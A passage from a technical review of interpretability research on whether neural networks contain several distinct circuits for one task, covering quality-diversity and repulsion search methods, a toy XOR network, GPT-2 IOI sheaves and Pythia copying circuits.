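A full map can also be misleading if its cells are too coarse. Suppose we sort circuits in the XOR network by their number of nodes. Faithful circuits exist at every size from one to six, so MAP-Elites could fill all six cells with {*v*₁}, {*v*₁, *v*₆}, {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃}, {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₆}, the five-node circuit and the whole network. If the search then finds {*v*₂, *v*₄}, the algorithm discards it because it scores no higher than {*v*₁, *v*₆}, which already occupies the two-node cell. Every circuit in the finished map contains *v*₁, so *v*₁ looks indispensable. Separate cells for circuits with and without *v*₁ would prevent this,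 but we would have to suspect in advance that *v*₁ mattered.

### Following gradients

MAP-Elites makes random changes without regard to whether they improve anything. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) notes that this can make it slow when candidates have many parameters. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, replaced the random changes with steps along gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect a quantity. If *f* measures quality and *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the features, their simpler algorithm changes a candidate θ to

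θ′ = θ + |*c*₀|∇*f*(θ) + *c*₁∇*m*₁(θ) + … + *c*ₖ∇*m*ₖ(θ)

The algorithm draws the coefficients *c* at random. The absolute value around *c*₀ means the quality term always pushes towards higher quality, while the other coefficients can push each feature up or down. The rest works as in MAP-Elites. A more elaborate version, CMA-MEGA, tries several sets of coefficients at each step and shifts its future choices towards those that most improved the archive.

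On one benchmark with 1,000 parameters, MAP-Elites filled 1.17% of the cells and CMA-MEGA filled all of them, so MAP-Elites missed solutions that existed for nearly 99% of the cells. Adding a gradient for quality alone to MAP-Elites raised its coverage only to 1.67%, so most of the improvement came from the gradients of the features. But in a search for varied images, the basic CMA-MEGA filled 8.6% of the cells, compared with 23.2% for MAP-Elites. CMA-MEGA overtook MAP-Elites, filling 30.7%, only after Fontaine and Nikolaidis changed its rule for taking steps.

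Following gradients also requires small steps, which aren't possible here because a node is either in a circuit or out of it. *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces* (2023) gets around this by using gradients to set the probabilities with which the search draws new discrete candidates.

### Sequential repulsion

Instead of filling a map, we can find one solution, penalise resemblance to it, and search again:

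```
S ← empty list
repeat:
    x ← the candidate that maximises
        quality(x) − λ × (resemblance of x to the members of S)
    if x passes the quality test: add x to S
```

Chen and colleagues found their second IOI sheaf in GPT-2 small with a penalty of this kind.

In the XOR network, suppose the first search returns the smallest faithful circuit, {*v*₁}. Four faithful pairs of nodes don't include *v*₁, and the second search might return one of them, {*v*₂, *v*₄}. The third can then return {*v*₃, *v*₅}. Only *v*₆ is left, so there is no fourth disjoint circuit. These three circuits provide at most two mechanisms, because the two pairs do the same arithmetic on duplicate nodes.

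The search's result depends heavily on the first solution. If we start from the five-node circuit that greedy removal returns, *v*₆ is the only unused node. A search restricted to disjoint circuits would then find no alternative, although three disjoint circuits exist.

Fu and colleagues show that requiring a smaller distance between solutions avoids this problem in principle. Suppose the best possible set contains *M* solutions, each at least δ from the others, and the sequential search requires a distance of only δ/2. Each pick rules out at most one member of the best set, because two members that were both less than δ/2 from the same pick would be less than δ from each other. Before the *i*-th pick, the search has therefore ruled out at most *i* − 1 members, so that pick is at least as good as the *i*-th best member. The *M* sequential solutions are then at least as good in total as the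 best set, and they are at least δ/2 apart.

We can check this on the XOR network, using one minus the node overlap (IoU) as the distance. Disjoint circuits are then at distance 1. The five-node circuit is at distance 0.8 from {*v*₁} and 0.6 from {*v*₂, *v*₄}, so a threshold of 0.5 allows the search to find both. The proof assumes that every step finds the best available candidate, which searches of large networks can't guarantee.

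If the penalty, λ, is too small, the search returns the same solution again, and if it is too large, difference outweighs quality. Fu and colleagues raise the penalty while a new policy is too similar to an earlier one and lower it once the policy is different enough. When they fixed the penalty instead, the search found one strategy rather than three in the easiest football scenario and failed to converge in the other two scenarios. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) warns that even a search that meets its threshold can return a solution exactly at the minimum permitted difference.

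### Joint training

We can also search for several solutions at once and penalise resemblance between every pair. Teney and colleagues did this for the four-block images by training a set of networks to minimise

Σᵢ errorᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₓ ∇*g*ᵢ(*x*) · ∇*g*ⱼ(*x*)

The gradient ∇*g*ᵢ(*x*) measures how network *i*'s top score changes with each part of the input *x*. When two networks respond in the same way to the same parts, the product of their gradients is large, and so is the penalty.

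In all five runs with 32 networks, each of the four blocks had at least one network that used it. The best network for each block scored 96% on digits, 82% on house numbers, 69% on clothing and 61% on photographed objects. With eight networks, the best score on photographed objects was 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even in large sets, more networks used the easier blocks, so a small set can miss a difficult alternative despite the penalty.

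Training *M* solutions jointly means satisfying *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairwise requirements at once, which can take a lot of compute or make training unstable. Fu and colleagues compared joint training with sequential repulsion on a simple task in which each of several landmarks was a valid destination. With four landmarks and four policies, joint training found 2.0 landmarks on average and sequential repulsion found 3.5. With five of each, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5. Teney and colleagues succeeded with joint training, so sequential repulsion isn't the better choice everywhere.

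### Choosing the measure of difference

All these algorithms will exploit a poor measure of difference. Fu and colleagues point out that an idle player far from the ball in the football game can take random actions without affecting play. If the measure compares actions, it rates the resulting strategies as very different, even though the team plays the same way.

The XOR network also has an idle node, *v*₆. After repulsion has found the three disjoint circuits, {*v*₂, *v*₅} has an overlap of 1/3 with {*v*₂, *v*₄}. Adding *v*₆ lowers the overlap to 1/4 without changing the computation, so the search ranks {*v*₂, *v*₅, *v*₆} above {*v*₂, *v*₅}. A quality test that rejects circuits with removable nodes would prevent this.

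Measuring the distance between weights has a similar flaw. Teney and colleagues rejected it because reordering or rescaling a network's weights can leave its function unchanged. Comparing behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal internal differences either. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that elites with very different behaviour probably occupy a small part of the parameter space, because good solutions tend to have much in common.

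A coarse measure can work if it groups similar things together. When Lehman and Stanley divided their maze into 16 squares and treated all positions within a square as the same, novelty search took about three times as long but still solved the maze. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in opposite parts of the maze could have the same description, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

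### Setting the quality test

If the quality test is too loose, a search can find more dissimilar solutions by accepting less accurate ones. In the XOR network, each of the 48 unfaithful circuits gives the right output on exactly two of the four inputs. All 64 circuits therefore pass a test that requires 50% accuracy. These include the empty circuit, which looks like an excellent alternative because it has no overlap with any other circuit.

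Any stricter threshold admits only the 16 faithful circuits, but it can prevent a search from moving between them. Turning a faithful circuit that contains *v*₁ into one that doesn't requires changing at least three nodes, so a search that starts at {*v*₁}, changes one or two nodes at a time and discards every circuit that fails the threshold will never reach {*v*₂, *v*₄}.

One solution is to apply the strict test only to the circuits we report, and let the search keep circuits that fail it as stepping stones. The search could then go from {*v*₁} to {*v*₁, *v*₂}, then to {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₄}, and then to {*v*₂, *v*₄}. The two intermediate circuits are wrong, so MAP-Elites would keep them only while their cells held nothing better.

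## Searching for a second circuit inside one model

Hadad and colleagues designed their XOR network to contain duplicates. Training could also produce unintended duplicates, but we can only find out whether it does by searching trained networks.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They listed every circuit connecting the inputs to the output and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. The 85 perfect circuits mentioned earlier are the ones that never gave a wrong answer.

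A circuit shows only where a computation happens. To work out what each circuit computes, Méloux and colleagues checked, layer by layer, which logic gates each neuron could implement. A gate fits if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0. When several gates fitted, Méloux and colleagues counted each as a separate interpretation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

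They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each proposed mapping with interchange interventions on those neurons, checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. A mapping is perfect if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs. They found 159 perfect mappings for just two candidate algorithms, with some for each, leaving out any that a broader mapping already covered.

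These totals exaggerate the number of different computations. The 85 circuits are different parts of a network, but some of the interpretations and mappings are different descriptions of one computation. For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only in the final gate, which is "not the first input" in one and "the second input but not the first" in the other. Those gates disagree only when both of their inputs are 0, and working through the circuit shows that this never happens. Two of the XOR formulas they matched to the same network, ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)), can use the same two neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

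When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

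Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network that learns more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect is stronger in them.

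One experiment used a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But these circuits differ only in a handful of neurons near the output, so they count as different only in a weak sense.

### Penalising shared edges

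Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small with a method they call Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion. The method extends DiscoGP, a program that Yu, Niu and colleagues developed in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) to find a single circuit.

DiscoGP gives each edge *e* an adjustable number *l*ₑ. The function σ squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1, and a higher σ(*l*ₑ) makes the program more likely to keep the edge. At each step the program adds random noise, rounds every edge to on or off, runs the model with the "off" edges set to zero, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. The model's own weights never change. With repulsion added, the program minimises

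*L* = *L*fidelity + λₛ*L*sparsity + λ꜀*L*complete + λₒ*L*overlap

- *L*fidelity is −Σ log *p*(*ŷ*), where *p*(*ŷ*) is the probability that the sheaf gives to the full model's answer. It is low when the sheaf agrees with the model.
- *L*sparsity is the average of σ(*l*ₑ) over all edges, so every edge the program keeps has a cost.
- *L*complete concerns the complement, which is everything outside the sheaf. It is low when the complement gives every possible answer the same probability.
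- *L*overlap is the sum of σ(*l*ₑ) over edges that earlier sheaves used, divided by the total number of edges. This is the term that Chen and colleagues added.

Yu and colleagues defend setting edges to zero, despite its side effects, by arguing that the alternatives remove too little of the signal. On IOI, the signal on each edge and its replacement under an interchange intervention had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. A circuit that passes a test with patched edges may therefore still rely heavily on signals from edges outside it. When they ran a circuit from Conmy and colleagues' program with the other edges set to zero, it chose the right name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance.

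The two IOI sheaves in GPT-2 small pass this harder test with 100% accuracy. They share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though it is roughly double the 46 or so edges that two random sets of the same sizes (1,158 and 1,289 edges) would share. The overlap in nodes is much higher, at 64.2%, since each sheaf uses around 70% of the nodes. The two sheaves therefore use mostly the same components but connect them differently.

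Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for Python docstrings, where the model must supply the next variable name, and for six grammar tasks from the BLiMP collection. They also ran DiscoGP twice without the overlap penalty, using different random seeds, which gives a baseline for five of the tasks below.

| Task | Accuracy with repulsion | Overlap | Accuracy with restarts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
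| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 100%, 100% | 18.5% |
| Reflexive pronoun, gender | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 97.3%, 97.3% | 21.0% |
| Reflexive pronoun, number | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 99.3%, 98.7% | 21.1% |
| Determiner and noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 99.2%, 99.2% | 22.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 100%, 100% | 21.3% |

Restarts alone give pairs of sheaves that share only about a fifth of their edges. Repulsion reduces the overlap further, and on some tasks the second sheaf is noticeably less accurate.

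The 4.1% figure isn't typical of the method either. Chen and colleagues also used repulsion to produce a series of 20 IOI sheaves, and the first two overlap by 12.9%.

### Twenty sheaves

Only 11 edges appear in all 20 IOI sheaves in that series, compared with 20 edges in a matching series of 20 restarts without the penalty. Average accuracy was above 99.5% in both series. The penalty also increased the total number of different edges used across the sheaves from 6,560 to 7,382.

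Chen and colleagues conclude that the sheaves aren't converging on a common core. The shrinking intersection is weak evidence for this, because adding another set can never make an intersection larger. Comparison with chance suggests the opposite. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edge, and together they would cover about 14,000 edges, nearly twice as many as the real sheaves. In the repulsion series, the intersection reached 11 edges at the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there, even though the search penalised each of those edges. A few edges therefore seem very hard to avoid, although most of a sheaf is replaceable.

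Repulsion helped more in some tests than in others. On the basic determiner and noun task, all the sheaves shared 17 edges with or without repulsion. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, repulsion reduced the number of shared edges for IOI from 50 to 39, but those sheaves averaged only about 80% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that alternative circuits exist.

Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent example.

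### The quality test changes the answer

The number of circuits depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues showed this by running Edge Pruning, another gradient-based program, from several random seeds with each of two losses. Edge Pruning fills removed edges with patched values instead of zeros. The task loss depends only on the circuit's answer to the task. The other, KL divergence, compares the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's.

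On IOI, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 under the task loss and 0.340 under KL divergence. On docstrings, the figures were 0.109 and 0.344. Much of the variety among circuits therefore disappears when a circuit has to match everything the model predicts. The KL circuits were also bigger, averaging 499 edges on IOI compared with 320 for the task-loss circuits.

Yu and colleagues argue against KL divergence because it penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. If they are right, part of the higher overlap consists of edges unrelated to choosing a name. But under the task loss, any circuit that ranks one name above another is acceptable, even if its other predictions are nothing like the model's. Someone who claims that GPT-2 small has only one circuit for IOI therefore has to say whether they mean a circuit for ranking the names or one for matching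 the model's full predictions. Even under KL divergence, the most dissimilar pair of circuits shared only about a third of their edges, so the stricter test doesn't support a claim that the exact set of edges is unique.

The type of ablation also affects how much the circuits from different runs overlap. Chen and colleagues ran Conmy and colleagues' program repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited attention heads within a layer. With interchange ablation, the circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any of them. With zero ablation, they shared 302 of 6,951.

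### The subset-sum theorem

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a large model should have several dissimilar circuits for a task. They treat a circuit's output as the sum of contributions from its edges and show that, if there are enough possible circuits, two with very different edges must produce almost the same output.

Suppose a model has *E* edges and we consider all circuits with exactly *s* of them. For each prompt we track some of the model's logits (its scores for possible next tokens), and *D* is the number of prompts times the number of logits tracked per prompt. The argument has four steps.

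1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the *D* numbers, whatever other edges are present. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. If no contribution is larger than *B*, every sum lies between −*sB* and *sB*. Round each number to the nearest multiple of a small tolerance δ. There are then at most *K* = (⌈2*sB*/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ possible results. If the number of circuits, "*E* choose *s*", is larger than *K*, two circuits must round to the same result, so their outputs differ by at most δ.
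3. Let *V* be the number of circuits whose overlap with a given circuit is above some limit τ. If the number of circuits divided by *K* exceeds 1 + *V*, at least one result has so many circuits that two of them must overlap by τ or less.
4. If a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the model's first and second choices, the circuit makes the same prediction as the model.

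The counting condition is hard to meet. Each of the *D* numbers has at least two possible rounded values, so *K* is at least 2ᴰ. There are fewer than 2ᴱ circuits of any one size, so the condition fails unless *D* is smaller than *E*. With one edge for each head and MLP block, as in the theorem, *E* is 156 for GPT-2 small. If we track only the logits of the two names, the guarantee fails at 78 prompts. The graph in the experiments has about 32,500 edges, which would allow more prompts, but the theorem's assumptions refer to the logits of the whole vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even one prompt is too many. Dissimilar circuits may still exist when the condition fails, because it is sufficient but not necessary.

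A more basic gap lies between steps 3 and 4. The counting argument shows that two circuits resemble each other, but both could be wrong in the same way. The proof gets from resemblance to faithfulness by assuming that every circuit under consideration has logits within δ of the full model's, which is most of what it needs to prove.

The assumption of fixed contributions is also doubtful. It might hold for small changes to the full model, but these sheaves remove over 96% of the edges.

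Step 3 is useful on its own. If more than 1 + *V* circuits of the same size are faithful, at least two of them must overlap by τ or less, whether or not linearity holds. But nobody knows how many faithful circuits there are, so for now the case for several circuits depends on the experiments.

### Whether the intact model uses the second sheaf

The two IOI sheaves, *A* and *B*, share only 96 edges, so deleting *A* from the model leaves 93% of *B* in place. *B* alone is right every time, yet the model without *A* is right only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The model without *B* is right 45.8% of the time.

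This is a problem for the view that both sheaves work side by side in the intact model. *B* apparently can't take over from *A*, whereas the backup heads in GPT-2 small can take over when the main heads are removed.

One explanation is that *B* needs the 96 edges it shares with *A*. Another is interference from the roughly 30,000 edges that belong to neither sheaf and stay on when we delete *A*. These edges do no harm in the intact model, but without *A* they may carry distorted signals that overwhelm *B*. Restoring only the 96 shared edges after deleting *A* could distinguish the two explanations, because the network would again contain all of *B*. If accuracy recovered, the missing shared edges were the problem, but if it stayed near 46%, interference would be the better explanation. Chen and colleagues don't report this test.

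The low score is also partly a product of the training objective. *L*complete rewards sheaves whose removal reduces the model to chance, which favours including edges that every route to the answer depends on. The term also conflicts with independence, because if a model had two circuits that each worked whatever happened to the other, removing one would leave the task intact, and neither could satisfy *L*complete. A search for independent circuits should drop this term and look for a sheaf whose complement still gets the answer right.

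The search may also assemble sheaves that the model doesn't use at all. GPT-2 small has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ subsets of 1,158 edges, and choosing among them by gradient descent is itself a powerful form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier work in which researchers chose which weights of an untrained image classifier to keep, without adjusting any of them, and reached 65.4% accuracy on a ten-way task where guessing would give 10%.

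The obvious control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. *Break It Down* (2023) did this for its own subnetworks, because success in a random network would mean that a subnetwork's behaviour need not reflect anything the model had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls for interpretability research in general. It also distinguishes overdetermination, where a system has several pathways that are each sufficient, from underspecification, where the data fit many explanations. Two sheaves with perfect scores could result from either. Chen and colleagues report no random-weight control, so we don't know how much of the sheaves' success comes from GPT-2 and how much from the search.

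### The three-edge core

The single-mechanism claim could still hold if most edges are replaceable but every circuit shares an essential core. Chen and colleagues tested this by intersecting the IOI sheaves and keeping only edges on a path from the input to the output. An intersection of 11 edges still produced the right name over 90% of the time. They then searched exhaustively within those 11 and found three edges that score 86.7% on their own.

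The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and from that head to the output. A head's value input determines what it copies, while its query and key inputs determine where it attends. In this sheaf, the query and key inputs are cut.

It's surprising that so little can do IOI, but there is a plausible explanation. With no information about where to attend, the head should attend equally to every word so far. Wang and colleagues had already classed this head as one that lowers the score of names it attends to. If it does the same here, it will lower the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's, leaving the right name ahead. This is untested, but if it is correct, the chain solves IOI by crude counting, without most of the 26 heads in the original circuit.

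At first, the core seemed necessary. Removing it from the other sheaves cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the start, DiscoGP found no sheaf that scored above 80%.

They then split IOI into two templates by the order of the names. The right answer is always the first name in one ("Jason and Dustin… Dustin gave it to") and the second in the other ("Brian and Justin… Brian said to"). With the core still banned, they now found sparse, accurate sheaves for each template. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core looks indispensable only if we treat IOI as one task.

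But the split makes the task easier. On a single template, a sheaf can answer correctly by position, always picking the first name or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated. The searches may have found sheaves that do this. If so, they found circuits for two simpler behaviours, which doesn't show that the core is unnecessary for the original one. Running each sheaf on the other template would test this, since a sheaf that uses only position should get nearly everything wrong there.

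The full model might also use different mechanisms for the two templates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits separately for several variants of the same task and tested each on the other variants. Fewer than half of these transfers were faithful. A similar difference between the two templates would be evidence against a single mechanism for all inputs, but it wouldn't give us a second circuit for any one input.

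Chen and colleagues also removed the core edges from the full model, leaving everything else on:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is essential, but removing any two makes accuracy collapse. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model tends to choose the repeated name.

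Cutting one link in a chain should stop it as completely as cutting all three, so the chain can't explain why the second cut does the damage. These edges must affect the answer in other ways. For instance, head 7 also writes to later components, which it can still reach when its direct edge to the output is cut. Until someone traces those routes, it's hard to say what the model relies on.

The claim of "no indispensable components" therefore holds for single edges but is unproven for small groups. On the mixed task, every search that avoided the whole core failed. Even if the core is essential, it may not be specific to IOI. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different tasks overlap, even those for addition and ARC, a set of science questions, and almost every task could easily need the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

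### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz searched language models exhaustively, but only within groups of 12 MLP neurons. Six neurons in each group had the largest measured effects, and the other six were the next strongest according to a gradient estimate. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

The experiment on capital cities shows how a search could report two circuits by mistake. Zeroing the 12 neurons hurt the model's performance, but replacing their activations with ones from other capital questions did not. The neurons passed the usual checks, since random neurons had almost no effect and the group's effect was nearly as large on new questions. For eight of the ten questions, two non-overlapping subsets could each produce at least half of the full effect. If zero ablation were the only test, these results would look like good evidence of two separate circuits for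 recalling capitals.

The second experiment used questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the neurons' values from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. This made three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect.

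Here zero ablation and resampling mostly agreed. For groups that Yavuz chose by zero ablation in the Qwen model, setting the neurons to zero reduced the margin by a median of 1.31 times its original size, and giving them values from an unrelated question reduced it by 1.37 times. So these neurons respond to the content of the question. But part of the effect is disruption, because values copied from the wrong question also lowered the margin substantially in the groups chosen for copying.

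The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that switched the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of 28 cases, two disjoint subsets could each switch the answer (3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma). Such pairs were much more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher, though he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

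This is partly a matter of arithmetic. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so if the whole group can shift the answer by much more than the margin, we can often split it into two parts that are each strong enough to change the answer. This is easier when the margin is small, so whether disjoint subsets exist depends on how close the model was to changing its answer as well as on how it computes the answer.

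These subsets also differ from the IOI sheaves, because a sheaf can produce the right answer alone, whereas disturbing one of these subsets can make the model give a wrong answer. If a model had two independent mechanisms for reaching "Scar", disturbing one should leave the other to give the right answer. In these cases, disturbing either subset is enough to lose that answer, so the subsets look more like two weak points in one computation than two separate computations.

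## Deciding whether two circuits are two mechanisms

In the six-node XOR network, {*v*₂, *v*₄} shares no nodes with {*v*₁} or {*v*₃, *v*₅}, but it does the same arithmetic as {*v*₃, *v*₅} and different arithmetic from {*v*₁}. So low overlap, like that between the two IOI sheaves in GPT-2 small, can't show whether a second circuit is a new mechanism or a copy of the first.

In a large network, the copies can differ slightly. If a head's signal can reach a later head either directly or through an MLP block, a circuit can carry out the same computation using either route. A program that deletes edges one at a time may keep only one of the routes, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

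### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that differ in their edges also differ in what they compute. In their task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. It should continue with the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the team could vary how often the words occurred in the model's training data without changing the task.

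They made four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew words in proportion to their frequency. They ran Conmy and colleagues' program on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of prompts per condition, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and removing its edges from the model cut the model's accuracy to almost zero.

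The overlap between circuits was only weak evidence that they were specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model, but the difference was small, at 0.013 to 0.032, and comparable to the variation between samples from a single band. The other initial sign of specialisation was that the circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models.

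To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
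| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The other bands got 81% to 97% of the benefit. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

Bayat Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. Yet the gains in the table equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models. Both results could hold if the added edges were all those in a band's circuit outside the core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions. The high transfer would then be less surprising and weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

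Other results support the main conclusion without relying on this test. A looser core, of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Circuits from different samples of the same band also worked almost equally well on each other's prompts, although some sets of three circuits shared only 21% of their edges. The strict core was rich in the usual parts of a copying mechanism: heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next.

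Transfer was worse in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rarer words' circuits, which contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, rarer words no longer had consistently larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer on that task was again high, at 94% to 99%.

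### Edges or whole components

The results also depend on which edges researchers keep when they test a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the selected edges, while in source-level evaluation they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, including many that the search rejected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strict core both ways. Source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, so source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It can also hide a real difference between two circuits, because circuits that connect the same components differently become identical once we restore all the outgoing edges.

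### Swapping internal states between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, which don't depend on the extracted circuits. They copied the model's internal state at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between same-band and cross-band pairs.

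This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it sounds. The figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which in three of the five models was at the very end of the network. By then the state may already contain the answer, and copying an answer should work however the model computed it. The swaps show that the bands produce their answers in a common format. Swapping intermediate results, such as the match between the repeated words and their earlier occurrence, would give more evidence about the steps leading to the answer.

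One real difference between the bands was that the models' answers settled later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain the delay. A single mechanism might run later on rare words, so the delay alone doesn't establish a second one.

### What these tests could have missed

To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the token that had followed the query earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

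Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules in training. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. This confirmed, before the circuit search began, that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

The same search and tests then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

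So the method can distinguish two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, which is about as large a difference as two mechanisms in a transformer can have. The control doesn't test how well the method would separate two mechanisms that share most of their heads, or mechanisms that compete inside a pretrained language model.

According to a power analysis, the smallest own-band advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. The observed advantages, 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, were close to this limit and statistically significant in all five models.

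Bayat Makou and colleagues treat this remaining advantage as a by-product of the ablation, because it vanished when they set the missing edges to zero. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no gain on any band, so the comparison was informative mainly in Pythia-160M, where both gains were 0.127. When they used averages instead of zeros, the own-band advantage was 0.015 to 0.069, though it wasn't statistically significant in any model. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

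A more basic limitation is that the transfer test can only detect mechanisms that work better on some inputs than on others. The circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} in the XOR network both give the correct output on every input, so each would transfer perfectly to any test set, although they do different arithmetic. A language model could likewise have two copying mechanisms that each work for both rare and common words.

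The evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues directly supports two explanations for the variety of circuits: the search is unstable, and many different sets of edges can pass the same test. They say their results are also consistent with a model having several independent pathways, but don't prove it. The study is therefore good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that each model has only one copying mechanism.

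### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

The most direct way to compare two mechanisms is to work out both algorithms, but that takes a lot of manual work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without that work. They define an interpretation as an algorithmic explanation of a model, and an implementation of that interpretation as any model it correctly explains. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

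One method samples implementations, since nobody can list them all. It starts from a model and its circuit and alters components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then compares the models' internal representations, using a distance that is small when a linear transformation can turn one model's representations into the other's.

```
s ← 0
repeat n times:
    sample two variants of model 1: A and A′
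    sample two variants of model 2: B and B′
    if A is at least as close to A′ as to B: add 1 to s
    if B is at least as close to B′ as to A: add 1 to s
return 1 − |s/n − 1|
```

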